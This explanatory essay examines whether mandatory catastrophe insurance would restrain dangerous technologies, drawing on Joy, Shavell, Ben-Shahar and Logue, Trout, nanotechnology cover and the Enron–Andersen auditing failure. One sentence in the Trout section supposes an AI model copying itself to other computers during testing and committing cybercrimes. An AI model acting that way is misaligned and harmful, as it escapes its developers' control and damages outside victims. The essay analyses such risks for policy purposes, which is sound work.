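# Disaster insurance and liability as a check on dangerous technologies, and whether insurers would enforce it

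## The proposal to make dangerous technologies carry disaster insurance

Some people propose governing technologies that could cause a catastrophe by requiring developers to carry disaster insurance. A company would be liable for the harm its technology causes, and the law would forbid it to develop the technology without insurance to cover the damages. Most countries already impose an insurance mandate of this kind on car owners, and the United States imposes one on operators of nuclear power plants. Supporters of a mandate for dangerous new technologies want victims to be paid, but their main interest is the price of the insurance, which should rise with the danger so that the riskiest projects become too expensive to run.

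Bill Joy, the programmer who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide public between 2004 and 2006. He came to it because he was alarmed about technology. In October 1999 Joy, in *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, warned that the powerful technologies of the new century would be small, portable and within the reach of small groups. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, the longer version, which was a Wired cover story, singled out robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. Unlike an atomic bomb, which takes rare materials and a large plant, a designed virus or a self-copying machine might take only knowledge to make, and once loose it would make more of itself. Joy called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass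 destruction", as quoted by Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*.

The essay proposed relinquishment, meaning that people should agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue some of the knowledge behind them. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tech Patriarch Sees Need to Keep Robotic, Genetic Genies in Bottle* that most industry leaders politely dismissed this as hysterical pessimism. Dixon found little else in the essay that anyone could put into practice.

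Joy told Casey Walker that year, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, that he worried less about a James Bond megalomaniac than about a normal business venture with a disastrous outcome that nobody foresaw. This remark bears on insurance more than anything in the essay because, although a terrorist does not apply for a policy, a business with investors and a bank account might have to buy one.

### From relinquishment to the actuary

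By late 2003 Joy had an explanation for why markets funded dangerous technologies, but he had shelved a book on the subject because his own solutions did not satisfy him. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, Reiss (2003) pointed out that investors were still pouring money into genomics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy replied that they did not have to pay for the damage, and that market cost equations left things out, above all catastrophes and the value of human survival. He did not want the government to step in either, because he thought centralized strategies do not work, and he cited Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon plan for mass surveillance. He wanted scientists to police themselves, perhaps under something like a Hippocratic oath.

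Joy discussed insurance in Jon Gertner's 2004 profile of him for the New York Times Magazine. According to an account of the profile by John Heron, a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, Joy said that markets are very good at "go" and not very good at "stop". He thought businesses should have to insure against catastrophe if they did research that their peers judged risky. He also wanted guilds of scientists that could keep some ideas secret. A guild might then refuse to give a firm genetic data, insurance costs might bankrupt the firm, or its liabilities might scare off investors.

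Two years later, Joy proposed a larger role for insurance in about one minute of a nearly nineteen-minute TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about* (Joy, 2006). He said that trying to regulate problems away probably wouldn't work, so society should make the cost of catastrophe part of the cost of doing business. People whose work carried a higher cost of catastrophe would have to insure against it. The maker of a new drug would have to convince an insurer's actuary, who estimates how likely and how large a loss would be, instead of a regulator. In *How much do we need to know?*, a New Scientist interview from the same conference (Huang, 2006), Joy concluded that dangerous things would become expensive and the most expensive would leave the market. He summed up the proposal as less regulation and more accountability.

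The proposal changed between 2004 and 2006. In the profile, a firm's scientific peers decide which work is risky, and insurance is one of several checks. In the talk and the interview, insurers judge the risk through the prices they charge, and this pricing replaces official approval even for ordinary products.

Joy's 2006 proposal to use markets to handle catastrophe is consistent with his 2003 claim that they cannot handle it. His complaint in 2003 was about a missing cost, and compulsory insurance adds that cost. To take an example with invented figures, suppose a laboratory earns a profit of $6 million a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 million a year ($10 billion divided by 1,000). If the laboratory never has to pay for the damage, it stays open, although it does more harm on average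 than it earns. If it must insure, the premium will be at least $10 million and the laboratory will close. Now suppose that better containment costs $3 million a year and cuts the risk to one in 10,000. The expected damage falls to $1 million, the premium falls to a little more than that, and the laboratory can pay for both and keep almost $2 million. The laboratory then has a reason to improve its containment without anyone in government having to know what good containment looks like.

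That last step also fits Joy's distrust of centralized strategies, because it leaves the judgment of each project to people who will lose money if they judge badly, rather than to the state. The state still has a great deal to do, since the law must require the cover and the courts must enforce liability for damages. Joy also saw a role for the law. He complained that scientists, engineers and businessmen bear no personal responsibility for the consequences of their actions, and said the law must restore it.

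The plan does not address two of Joy's worries. A premium reflects the damages a court could award, so it cannot reflect the value of human survival, which he had put on his list in 2003. The plan also does not deal with malicious individuals, the main subject of both the talk and the New Scientist interview. For them, Joy repeated his earlier call for limits on access to dangerous information, such as the gene sequences of pathogens.

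### The terms of the argument

The problem Joy described is uncompensated harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. For example, if a dry cleaner's solvent seeps into a neighbour's well, the neighbour bears part of the cost of cleaning shirts, so the price of a clean shirt is too low.

Liability law can make those who cause harm pay for it, under either of two rules. Under negligence, they pay only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Suppose a contractor blasting rock on a building site cracks the wall of the house next door. If he followed good practice, he owes nothing under negligence but must pay for the wall under strict liability, though the neighbour must still show that the blasting cracked it.

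Neither rule can make someone pay more than he has. A roofer with a van and $20,000 in savings who sets fire to a $500,000 house is judgment-proof, meaning his assets are too small to pay what he owes. Because he can never lose more than he has, the threat of damages gives him no more reason to be careful about a whole street than about one garage. A firm that could cause a catastrophe is in the same position, whatever its size, if the damage could exceed everything it owns. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory, since an insurer can pay a larger sum.

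The contract sets how much the insurer pays. The $1,000 a driver pays for a year's cover is the premium. If the policy limit is $100,000 and the driver injures someone whose treatment costs $300,000, the insurer pays $100,000. The driver must pay the other $200,000 or, if the driver is judgment-proof, the injured person must bear it. An exclusion removes a whole kind of loss from the contract. For example, a home policy may cover fire and burst pipes but not floods.

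Insurance can also make people less careful, a problem called moral hazard. A cyclist insured against theft may stop using a second lock. Insurers counter this by leaving part of the loss with the customer, requiring the lock, or charging more after a claim. Joy's plan depends on these measures working. If they fail, compulsory insurance compensates victims but leaves the danger unchanged or makes it worse.

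An insurer that covers ten thousand houses on one stretch of coast cannot average out the losses from a hurricane, because the losses are correlated: the storm hits all the houses at once. So the insurer buys reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, from a larger firm that also covers earthquakes in Japan and hail in Germany.

The last of these is the gatekeeper, a private party who can stop misconduct by withholding approval that someone needs. In countries where cars must pass a yearly inspection, for example, the garage is a gatekeeper because it can keep a car with bad brakes off the road by refusing the certificate. But the car's owner pays the garage and can go elsewhere next year. An insurer selling compulsory cover would also be a gatekeeper that depends on its customers for income.

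### Nanotechnology as an early trial

Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies and promotes nanotechnology, brought the proposal to the industry it concerned by reprinting Joy's New Scientist answer on the institute's website. She thought it was no coincidence that Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, was sponsoring a nanotechnology project at the International Risk Governance Council. In another post, *Making nanotechnology safer through insurance*, she counted Foresight among those who had called for insurance as a safety tool, and pointed out that the idea depends on insurers being willing to take on the job. She found some comfort in a report in which the reinsurance specialist Guy Carpenter forecast a period of study, then a short phase of fear fed by rumours, and finally routine cover.

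Swiss Re was less sure. *Regulating Nanotechnology* (Rakhlin, 2008) lists the reinsurer's conditions for a working insurance market. Insurers must be able to estimate the likelihood and size of losses. The losses must come at unpredictable times and not by the customer's choice. There must be enough exposed customers to share the risk, and the premium must give the insurer a fair chance of profit over the long run. Swiss Re judged that nanotechnology failed several of these conditions badly. Nobody could assess the risks, one accident might hit many companies, industries and regions at once, and the loss might exceed what private insurers could pay. The risks could not be assessed partly because there was too little research. A count cited by Rakhlin found that about fifty of the more than 10,000 scientific articles on nanotechnology in 2005 dealt with health, safety or the environment.

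Rakhlin, then a law student at Duke University, saw that if insurers learn how dangerous a process is only after accidents, they cannot use premiums to reward care beforehand, and moral hazard goes unchecked. He still wanted mandatory insurance, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on insurance for nuclear accidents. Anyone doing nanotechnology research or development would need coverage. The premiums would go into a pool shared among insurers, the federal government would pay for losses beyond the pool, and firms in the scheme would be protected from lawsuits. To deal with moral hazard, he proposed fees high enough to keep out the least responsible firms.

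This last part is hard to accept, because an insurer that cannot tell a careful laboratory from a careless one can only charge both the same high fee, which keeps out whoever is short of money. Rakhlin more or less concedes this when he says that a promising start-up should be able to find a sponsor to pay for its cover. He also had a different purpose from Joy, whom he does not cite. Joy wanted some research to stop, whereas Rakhlin assumed that accidents would happen and wanted to compensate the victims without scaring off innovators.

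A proposal on nuclear proliferation, *Insure to Assure* (Michel-Kerjan and Decker, 2009), was further from Joy's. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and some countries want such a plant because they fear that a foreign supplier will cut off their fuel for political reasons. *Insure to Assure* proposed that countries join a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which would compensate any member whose supply stopped and would buy reinsurance on the private market. With less to fear, a country would have less reason to build its own plant. The scheme is at most loosely related to Joy's idea, because nobody in it pays for harm done to others. Michel-Kerjan and Decker granted that it would have little effect on a government that wanted the bomb.

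Meanwhile, insurers were covering nanotechnology without having decided to, because ordinary liability policies, as Rakhlin noted, did not mention it and so did not exclude it. On 24 September 2008 the Continental Western Group, an American insurer, announced that it would no longer pay for injury or damage connected with nanotubes or with nanotechnology in any form. Some months later, Rhitu Chatterjee of the journal Environmental Science & Technology found that the statement had disappeared from the company's website, that many people had criticised the decision as hasty and ill-informed, and that the feared wave of similar exclusions had not come. A Foresight writer who signs as Jim relayed these findings in *Insurance industry looking for more data on nanotechnology risks*. It is unclear whether Continental Western restored the cover or only stopped publicising the exclusion.

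Joy's plan depended on insurers charging more for more dangerous work, and neither response did that. Silent cover costs a reckless firm no more than a careful one. A blanket exclusion treats a sunscreen and an untested nanotube alike, and a firm can carry on without insurance where no law requires it. If insurance had been mandatory, the same exclusion would have shut down every firm that could not find another insurer. A mandate would therefore give private insurers a lot of power over which firms can operate, and people disagree about how they would use it.

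Supporters of compulsory insurance expect insurers who must pay for disasters to charge more for riskier technologies and refuse to cover the most dangerous ones. They think insurers would do this more reliably than officials with no money at stake. Critics reply that insurers depend on fees from the firms they are supposed to restrain, and will give in to them as the auditor Arthur Andersen gave in to its client, the energy company Enron.

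## The case that insurers would restrain risk better than regulators

The argument for relying on insurers starts from the judgment-proof firm, which can't pay for all the harm it might cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out how such a firm behaves. He gave the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage simply because it would never have to pay for most of that damage.

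### The firm that cannot pay

A hypothetical example shows how little reason a judgment-proof firm can have to be careful. Suppose a firm has $1 billion in assets and, each year, a one in 1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safety system costing $20 million a year would halve the chance of an accident, saving society $50 million a year in expected harm, so the firm ought to install it.

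The firm itself would save far less. An accident would cost it $1 billion, which is everything it has, so the system would cut its expected loss from $1 million a year to $500,000. It would be spending $20 million to save $500,000. In Shavell's notation, the firm chooses the level of care *x* that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *y* is the firm's assets, here $1 billion. The best level for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *h* is the harm, here $100 billion.

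These figures assume strict liability. A negligence rule would help a little. If courts counted the safety system as reasonable care, a firm that installed it would owe nothing after an accident, and would save the whole $1 million instead of half of it. Shavell found that firms generally start taking proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. But $1 million is still far less than $20 million. And a careful firm would pay nothing for the accidents that happened anyway, so it would have no reason to ask whether the business was worth running at all.

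Now suppose the law makes the firm insure for the full $100 billion, and the insurer charges the expected loss, with nothing added for costs or profit. The premium is $100 million a year without the safety system and $50 million with it, so the firm installs the system and comes out $30 million a year ahead. The premium and the system together cost $70 million a year, and if the business cannot earn that much, it closes. Shavell proved the general result that compulsory full cover leads customers to take the efficient amount of care if insurers can observe how careful they are.

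A firm in this position would not buy the policy by choice, because 99 percent of the premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to its victims. So the cover has to be compulsory.

The required cover also has to be large. If the law requires only $2 billion, the premium is $2 million without the safety system and $1 million with it. Installing the system saves the firm $1 million on the premium and $500,000 on the expected loss of its own assets, a total of $1.5 million, so the firm still doesn't install it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, showed that someone who has to buy cover takes as much care as if the harm were equal to his assets plus his cover. Here that sum is $3 billion. It would have to reach $40 billion before a one-in-2,000 reduction in risk was worth $20 million a year, so the policy limit would have to be at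 least $39 billion. With a lower limit, the mandate would provide some money for victims, but the firm would not install the safety system.

This assumes that the insurer can tell whether a firm has the system. If it cannot, it will charge every such firm $100 million, and a firm that spends $20 million on safety will get no reduction in its premium. Full cover then makes the firm slightly less careful than no cover, because halving the risk is worth half a million dollars to an uninsured firm and nothing to an insured one. In Shavell's model, fully insured customers take no care if their insurers cannot observe them. He thought insurers would find equipment easier to check than behaviour, and gave the example of a utility whose insurer cannot tell how well it trains its nuclear plant operators. Presumably such a utility would buy the safety devices that earned a discount and spend less on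 training.

Even an insurer that could not observe how careful a firm was would do some good, since a business that could not earn $100 million a year would still have to close. But Shavell showed in 2005 that in these conditions it may be better to bar firms below a minimum level of assets, because the remaining firms then have their own money at risk. Such a rule also bars some firms that should be allowed to operate. In his earlier paper, Shavell imagined a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, but so rarely that the expected loss was about $100,000. An owner who could easily pay the $100,000 might not have the millions, and an asset requirement would bar that owner, while insurance would let the plant operate.

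Shavell's model cannot settle whether insurers would restrain risk better than regulators, because it assumes that only insurers might be able to observe how much care a firm takes. The 2005 version rules this out for the state, on the grounds, given in a footnote, that the state might have less expertise. If officials could observe care as well as insurers, they could order the firm to install the $20 million system and fine it for refusing. The case for insurers therefore needs a separate argument that they will find out more than officials and make better use of what they learn.

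### What an insurer can do

Two law professors, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), make the fullest version of that argument in *Outsourcing Regulation*. They claim that insurance often reduces moral hazard instead of causing it, because insurers turn a vague threat of being sued into a concrete list of things to do. Much of the article lists the ways insurers do this.

An insurer's most basic tool is a premium that varies with the risk. Insurers that cover pollution, for example, give discounts of up to 30 percent to firms that join private environmental management schemes, which have stricter codes than the law and audit sites in person. The insurer sets the discount, and the factories that can meet the code cheaply will join, so the insurer does not have to decide whether joining is worthwhile for each factory. A regulator, by contrast, usually has to impose a safety rule on everyone or no one.

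A deductible leaves the first part of any loss with the customer. A driver who must pay the first few hundred dollars of a repair bill has some reason to park carefully. Deductibles suit small losses much better than catastrophes. An insurer cannot make the firm in the example pay a deductible larger than its $1 billion in assets, and a deductible of that size would restore only the half-million-dollar incentive the firm had before it was insured.

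The insurer then needs to know what the firm is doing, and insurers do carry out inspections. Ben-Shahar and Logue's shorter version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes pollution insurers who send engineers to landfills to examine how they were built and how waste is disposed of, and to give instruction where needed. According to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, American nuclear insurers employ specialised engineers to inspect power stations regularly, and pass the reports and recommendations on to the plants' owners.

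An insurer can also make safety a condition of cover. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear utilities' mutual, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry polices itself. Trout mentions a case in which the institute took warnings that a utility had ignored to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and got the chief executive and the chief operating officer dismissed. This is probably the best example of private discipline in an industry that can cause catastrophes, although some of the pressure came from the involvement of a public regulator.

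The bluntest way for an insurer to restrain risk is to refuse to cover it. Ben-Shahar and Logue give an example from tax. Some insurers will cover a company against the risk that the authorities reject its reading of an unclear tax law, and they hire leading tax lawyers to study the transaction first. But these insurers have stayed away from abusive tax shelters, where the only real uncertainty is whether the company will get caught.

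The remaining tools change what a whole industry does. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings that are often stricter than the government's. Insurers have also lobbied for laws to make safety devices such as airbags compulsory. An insurer with millions of customers gets fewer claims if manufacturers build safer cars, so it has a reason to fund crash tests, while an individual driver would gain almost nothing from paying for one. Stricter laws also appeal to insurers because customers cannot escape them by switching to a rival.

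Insurers developed most of these methods to protect themselves from bad customers, and some lose their force when the customer is judgment-proof. For example, checking every application would cost too much, so insurers often accept the answers and investigate only the customers who later claim. If the answers were false, they cancel the policy and refuse to pay. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as a cheap way to keep applicants honest, and for homeowners it probably is. But suppose the firm in the example falsely claims to have installed a safety system. It saves $50 million a year on the premium and avoids the system's $20 million cost. If the lie comes out after an accident, the firm loses its $1 billion, but the expected cost of that loss is only $1 million a year. Leaving prison aside, lying is very profitable for the firm. An insurer of catastrophes therefore has to act before the accident,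 by setting the premium, inspecting the firm or refusing to cover it.

### Why insurers and not officials

Governments can do most of these things too, such as inspecting landfills, funding crash tests and taxing dangerous activities according to their risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that officials have weaker reasons to do them well. Officials' pay does not depend on results, they inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and the firms they watch often outpace them. Courts are in an even worse position, because they learn only what the two sides choose to bring to a lawsuit. On this view, insurers have four advantages, each of which depends on a premise that may not hold for a given technology.

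Above all, an insurer risks its own money. Ben-Shahar and Logue observe that an agency can continue its main tasks even if its information is wrong, because it does not pay for the harm. An insurer with wrong information loses profits and may go out of business. If the firm in the example quietly switched off its safety system, an insurer that failed to notice would undercharge it by $50 million a year, while an official who failed to notice would lose nothing before the accident and perhaps not much after it.

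This argument assumes that the insurer expects to pay. For that, the courts must hold the firm liable, the policy limit must be high, and the insurer must have the money and no prospect of passing the bill to the taxpayer. The people setting the price must also care about losses that may come long after they have left. An insurer that charged half of what it should for the one in 1,000 risk would still have a 98 percent chance of going twenty years without a claim, so the underwriter who set the price could retire with an excellent record.

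Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concedes that underwriters can be tempted to sell policies now and leave the consequences to their successors, but he thinks solvency rules contain this temptation fairly well. European insurers, for instance, must hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5 percent confidence, so each should fail only about once in 200 years. This is some reassurance, but an accident with a one in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year is five times rarer than the 1-in-200-year loss that insurers must be able to survive. Solvency rules also require public officials to supervise insurers, even though insurers are supposed to restrain risk better than those officials can.

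Insurers can also respond faster than regulators, because an insurer can change its price when a policy comes up for renewal, while an agency may need years to change a rule. Trout considers this especially valuable for a new technology because of the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody knows enough early on to write good rules, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change. A premium can start high and fall as the evidence comes in.

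To restrain risk, insurers need useful evidence before a catastrophe happens. Near misses, failed tests and inspection reports might provide it, if the firm has to share them. The absence of accidents is much weaker evidence. An insurer may well feel pressure to cut the price after ten years without an accident, but ten such years are very likely whether the yearly risk is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

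Ben-Shahar and Logue put a good deal of weight on competition, which can in principle make insurers stricter. Suppose one insurer offers the firm a policy for $100 million and asks no questions, while a rival offers one for $50 million on condition that the firm installs the $20 million system. The second option costs the firm $70 million in all, so the stricter insurer gets the business. As long as a safety measure saves more than it costs, an insurer that requires it can undercut one that doesn't. Insurers can therefore win customers by finding cheaper ways to prevent accidents, an incentive that regulators lack.

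But a third insurer might offer a policy for $40 million with no conditions, because it has badly underestimated the risk. The firm will take that one, since any policy satisfies the law. The argument holds only if insurers that underestimate risk lose money before they have taken most of the market. In car insurance they do, because claims come in every week. For a rare catastrophe, the insurer with the lowest estimate may look like the best-run company in the business for decades. This is a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize. Trout cites research suggesting that insurers have learned to guard against it by charging more when a risk is more uncertain, which would help if all of them did it.

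The last advantage is that insurers have information about many firms. They pool claims data through industry-owned rating bureaus and collect details of design, manufacture and quality control from the companies they cover. A product liability insurer may know from other customers' claims that a certain component fails, even if the manufacturer asking for cover has never had a problem with it. This advantage depends on having many similar firms and past accidents to learn from, which a new technology with half a dozen developers and no disasters lacks.

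In the 2024 paper, Trout answers that insurers do not need accident statistics. Nuclear insurers already use models that trace how one failure could lead to another, and he expects insurers of other catastrophic risks to do the same. He may be right, but a safety agency can also build such models. When both rely on engineering rather than claims data, the insurer's only remaining advantage is its motive.

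Some of these advantages require insurers to compete and others require them to cooperate, so for catastrophic risks a supporter has to choose between them. If insurers compete, one that pays for safety research or lobbies for a stricter law sees its rivals share the benefit, and one that gives good advice may see its customer take the advice to a cheaper company. Trout prefers a pool, and relies on the losses being so large that insurers would almost certainly have to combine their money to cover them, as they do in American nuclear liability through a single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers. A pool would remove the obstacles to joint research and lobbying, and a firm that had to be insured could not leave for a more lenient inspector. But it would also remove the competition that was supposed to keep insurers accurate.

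### When insurance does more good than harm

Ben-Shahar and Logue admit that insurers' interests sometimes diverge from society's, and that the "profit motive is not a panacea." By 2025, supporters and critics had collected many cases in which insurers had or had not made their customers safer. In an article, Trout tries to predict when insurers will have this effect.

Trout begins with an imaginary world in which everyone is rational and well informed, nobody is judgment-proof, and liability works as the law intends. Firms in that world already take the right amount of care, so insurance cannot make them safer and may make them less safe. In the real world, various distortions lead firms to take the wrong amount of care. Insurance then adds moral hazard, but it also brings in an insurer who may counter it with inspections, pricing and other tools. Insurance makes the world safer only if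 the insurer reduces risk more than moral hazard increases it, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect.

The framework fits the firm with $1 billion well. The firm could pay so little of the harm that it had an incentive of only $500,000 a year to halve the risk. Moral hazard can remove no more than that, while an insurer that covers the whole loss and can see the safety system provides an incentive of $50 million a year. Without insurance, a firm with the same technology and $200 billion in assets would have to pay for the whole accident itself. It would therefore install the system to save $50 million a year, and an insurer could at best leave that incentive intact.

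Besides firms' inability to pay, Trout lists several distortions that come from competition. Safety research costs a lot up front and rivals can often copy the results, so each firm does too little of it and hopes to use someone else's. A firm racing to be first to market may also earn more from a dollar spent on speed than from one spent on safety. Trout points out that even a perfectly accurate premium would not fix this, because the firm would face the same trade-off. The insurer would have to fund the research itself or impose a safety code on all the competitors it covers. It has some reason to do so, since it does not care which of its customers wins the race. But Trout expects it to establish a minimum level of safety, not the ideal one.

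People also misjudge rare events. They tend to treat a very small chance as zero, unless something has made it vivid, and then they may exaggerate it. Founders of new companies are often overconfident, and a manager who expects to stay for three years has little reason to spend this year's profit on preventing an accident that will probably not happen for centuries. An insurance premium makes the company pay for that risk every year, even if its managers are optimistic. Much of the research behind this part of the argument concerns consumers, although Trout cites work that finds the same biases in company managers.

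A firm might also count on the government to rescue it or to compensate its victims. Economists call this charity hazard. An insurance mandate reduces it by making the firm pay premiums before any disaster occurs.

One item on the list complicates the calculation for the judgment-proof firm. Trout discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who note that a firm destroyed by an accident loses its future profits as well as its present assets. If the firm in the example expected future profits worth $10 billion, halving the risk would be worth $5.5 million a year to it, which is eleven times the earlier figure but still much less than $20 million. A firm already close to bankruptcy for ordinary commercial reasons will instead cut safety spending to stay in business. Evans and Gilpatric doubt that insurance would help such a firm, partly because insurance delays the cost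 of an accident, and they prefer minimum asset requirements. Trout answers that premiums bring much of that cost forward, and that an asset requirement would push more firms towards bankruptcy. His second point is reasonable, though a large premium would also strain a struggling firm.

Trout sorts accidents by who suffers and by how large and frequent the losses are, to find where insurance is most likely to help. Customers, such as the users of a power tool, can protect themselves to some extent by refusing to buy dangerous products or by paying more for safe ones, so the market already gives the manufacturer a reason to be careful. The neighbours of a leaking waste plant have no such influence. Shavell similarly argued in 2005 that insurance requirements tend to be undesirable if a firm's victims are its own customers and useful only if they are outsiders.

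Frequency matters because firms learn from accidents that keep happening. The managers of a factory with an injury every month already know that its machines are dangerous, but those at a company whose industry has never had a disaster can go on believing that it never will. Trout therefore concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that strike people outside the firm and cause losses above $100 million. His examples include a core meltdown, a major oil spill, and an AI model that copies itself to other computers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. "Insurers will never replace the police," he writes, and he leaves out deliberate attacks, which nobody can insure themselves to commit.

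Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably gain customers if governments required AI developers to buy insurance. He says that the company did not fund the research and that two non-profits, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, supported it. His interest does not make the argument wrong, and he concedes a good deal that an advocate might not have, including most accidents to customers. But applying his framework takes a lot of judgment. It draws mainly on economic theory, and he does not try to measure either the moral hazard or the insurer's correction, so two people could agree on every distortion he lists and still disagree about whether insurance would increase or reduce risk. Data on how accidents changed when governments required industries to insure are a better test.

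Insurers could do so much good on rare catastrophes because the distortions are largest there, but these are also the risks on which they have the least data and can be wrong for longest without finding out. Trout deals with this by separating the potential for a regulatory effect, which depends on the distortions, from the chance of realising it, which depends on the kind of risk, customer, insurer and market. In 2024 he claimed that none of the usual obstacles to insurers' safety work would be present for catastrophic AI risks. A year later he thought that insurers were unlikely to realise their full potential in AI by default, and that lawmakers would have to design the mandate carefully, down to what sort of insurer could sell the cover. This would give the state a much larger job than Joy had in mind when he proposed insurance as a way to have less regulation.

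## Enron, Arthur Andersen and the case that private gatekeepers give way

The case for insurers assumes that an insurer who discovers a danger will act on it, even if that means losing a customer. The collapse of Enron, an energy company, gives some reason to doubt this. American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to have its accounts audited by an outside accountant, much as an insurance mandate would require a developer to find an insurer. Enron chose and paid its own auditor, Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen's partners had serious doubts about some of Enron's dealings but certified its accounts anyway.

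### What Enron hid

*Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) gave an early and detailed account of these dealings. The three men were a committee of Enron's board, so they had some reason to be kind to the directors and hard on Andersen. Winokur had sat on the board's finance committee at the time of the dealings, although he took no part in the passages that judge the board. The investigators also saw only some of Andersen's working papers. But Enron had already admitted to several years of false accounts, and many of the report's figures come from that admission and from the company's own records.

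Much of the trouble involved a rule about partnerships. A company could leave a partnership's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the partnership and had invested, at its own risk, at least 3 percent of the value of the partnership's assets. In November 1997 Enron needed a new partner for a joint venture called JEDI, because the pension fund for California's public employees was selling its share. Without one, Enron would have had to show JEDI's debts as its own. It couldn't find an outside investor, so Michael Kopper, who worked in Enron's finance department, ran a new partnership called Chewco, which bought the share almost entirely with borrowed money. That broke the 3 percent rule, but Enron left the debts off its balance sheet for four years. When it corrected the accounts, its reported debt for 1997 rose by $711 million. Kopper had invested $125,000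 in Chewco, and he and a friend got more than $10 million back.

In 1999 Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up two more partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2. He managed and invested in them while they did business with Enron, and the board approved this knowing full well that it was a conflict of interest. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold the partnerships its interests in seven assets, which took them off its books in time for the quarterly results. It later bought back five of the seven. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value, and Fastow made at least $30 million in all.

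The most damaging deals were supposed to be hedges. In a real hedge, a company pays an outsider to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. Enron had reported large gains on its investments in other businesses and did not want to report losses if they fell, so it made hedging contracts with entities known as the Raptors. The Raptors' main asset was Enron's own shares, so their ability to cover Enron's losses largely depended on Enron's share price. The notes of a board committee meeting recorded that the arrangement "does not transfer economic risk but transfers P+L [profit and loss] volatility".

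The Raptors supplied more than 80 percent of the pre-tax earnings Enron reported for the second half of 2000. When Enron's shares and its investments fell together, the Raptors could not pay. In testimony printed in *Senate Hearing 107-773*, Powers estimated that more than 70 percent of Enron's reported earnings from the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001 were not real.

### What Andersen knew

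Andersen advised Enron on how to structure almost all of these deals, and billed it $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and the LJM partnerships on top of its audit fees. Its approval also reassured people who might have stopped Enron. In May 2000 the finance committee of Enron's board heard that the proposed Raptor might attract "accounting scrutiny", but that Andersen was "comfortable" with the plan.

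Some of what Andersen got wrong may have been plain error. Its chief executive told Congress that the firm was mistaken in 1999 when it decided that an entity behind one of the LJM1 hedges met the 3 percent rule. A mistake of that kind shows that an auditor can be incompetent, not that it gives in to clients. The evidence that Andersen gave in comes mainly from late 2000 and early 2001.

For 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. That year Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised Andersen's audit teams on difficult accounting questions, objected to Enron's plan to record a $50 million gain on a deal with Blockbuster, the video rental chain. A House committee later released his e-mails, which Fox News described in *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed*. In February 2001 Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client.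 They worried about Fastow's double role and how much he earned from it. But they thought that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and that Andersen could manage the risks, according to Fox News, and they kept the client.

Powers and colleagues report that David Duncan, the partner in charge of Andersen's Enron audit, spoke to the audit committee of Enron's board a week after an Andersen e-mail about Enron's disclosures of the partnership deals. He told the committee that Andersen had reviewed those disclosures and would approve the accounts without qualification. The committee did not hear about the serious reservations that Andersen partners had expressed to one another.

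Andersen took Bass off Enron matters the following month. An Andersen executive had written in his notes, "Client sees need to replace Carl."

In a television interview, Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that Enron's fees had made the firm less vigilant, CFO magazine reported. Nobody can prove what the partners were thinking, but they discussed the risks and the expected fees at the same meeting, and when Enron objected to a reviewer who had said no, the firm reassigned the reviewer.

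### The shredding and the trial

Andersen eventually stood up to Enron. In September 2001 it made the company reverse part of its accounting for the Raptors, which led to a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. By then Sherron Watkins, an accountant at Enron, had warned Duncan and another Andersen partner, Michael Odom, that trouble was coming.

On 9 October Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen's head office in Chicago, noted that "some SEC investigation is highly probable", according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Reverses Criminal Conviction of Arthur Andersen for Destroying Documents*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, had also missed the fraud. Three days later Temple suggested reminding the Enron team of Andersen's policy on documents. According to ABA Journal's *Of Motives and Memos*, the policy was to keep the key papers behind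 an audit and get rid of notes, drafts and memos. Enron announced its losses on 16 October, and the SEC began its inquiry the next day.

An Andersen manager told a House hearing that Duncan called an urgent meeting on 23 October and that his team then destroyed thousands of documents (Los Angeles Times, 2002). The team stopped on 9 November, a day after the SEC served a subpoena. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

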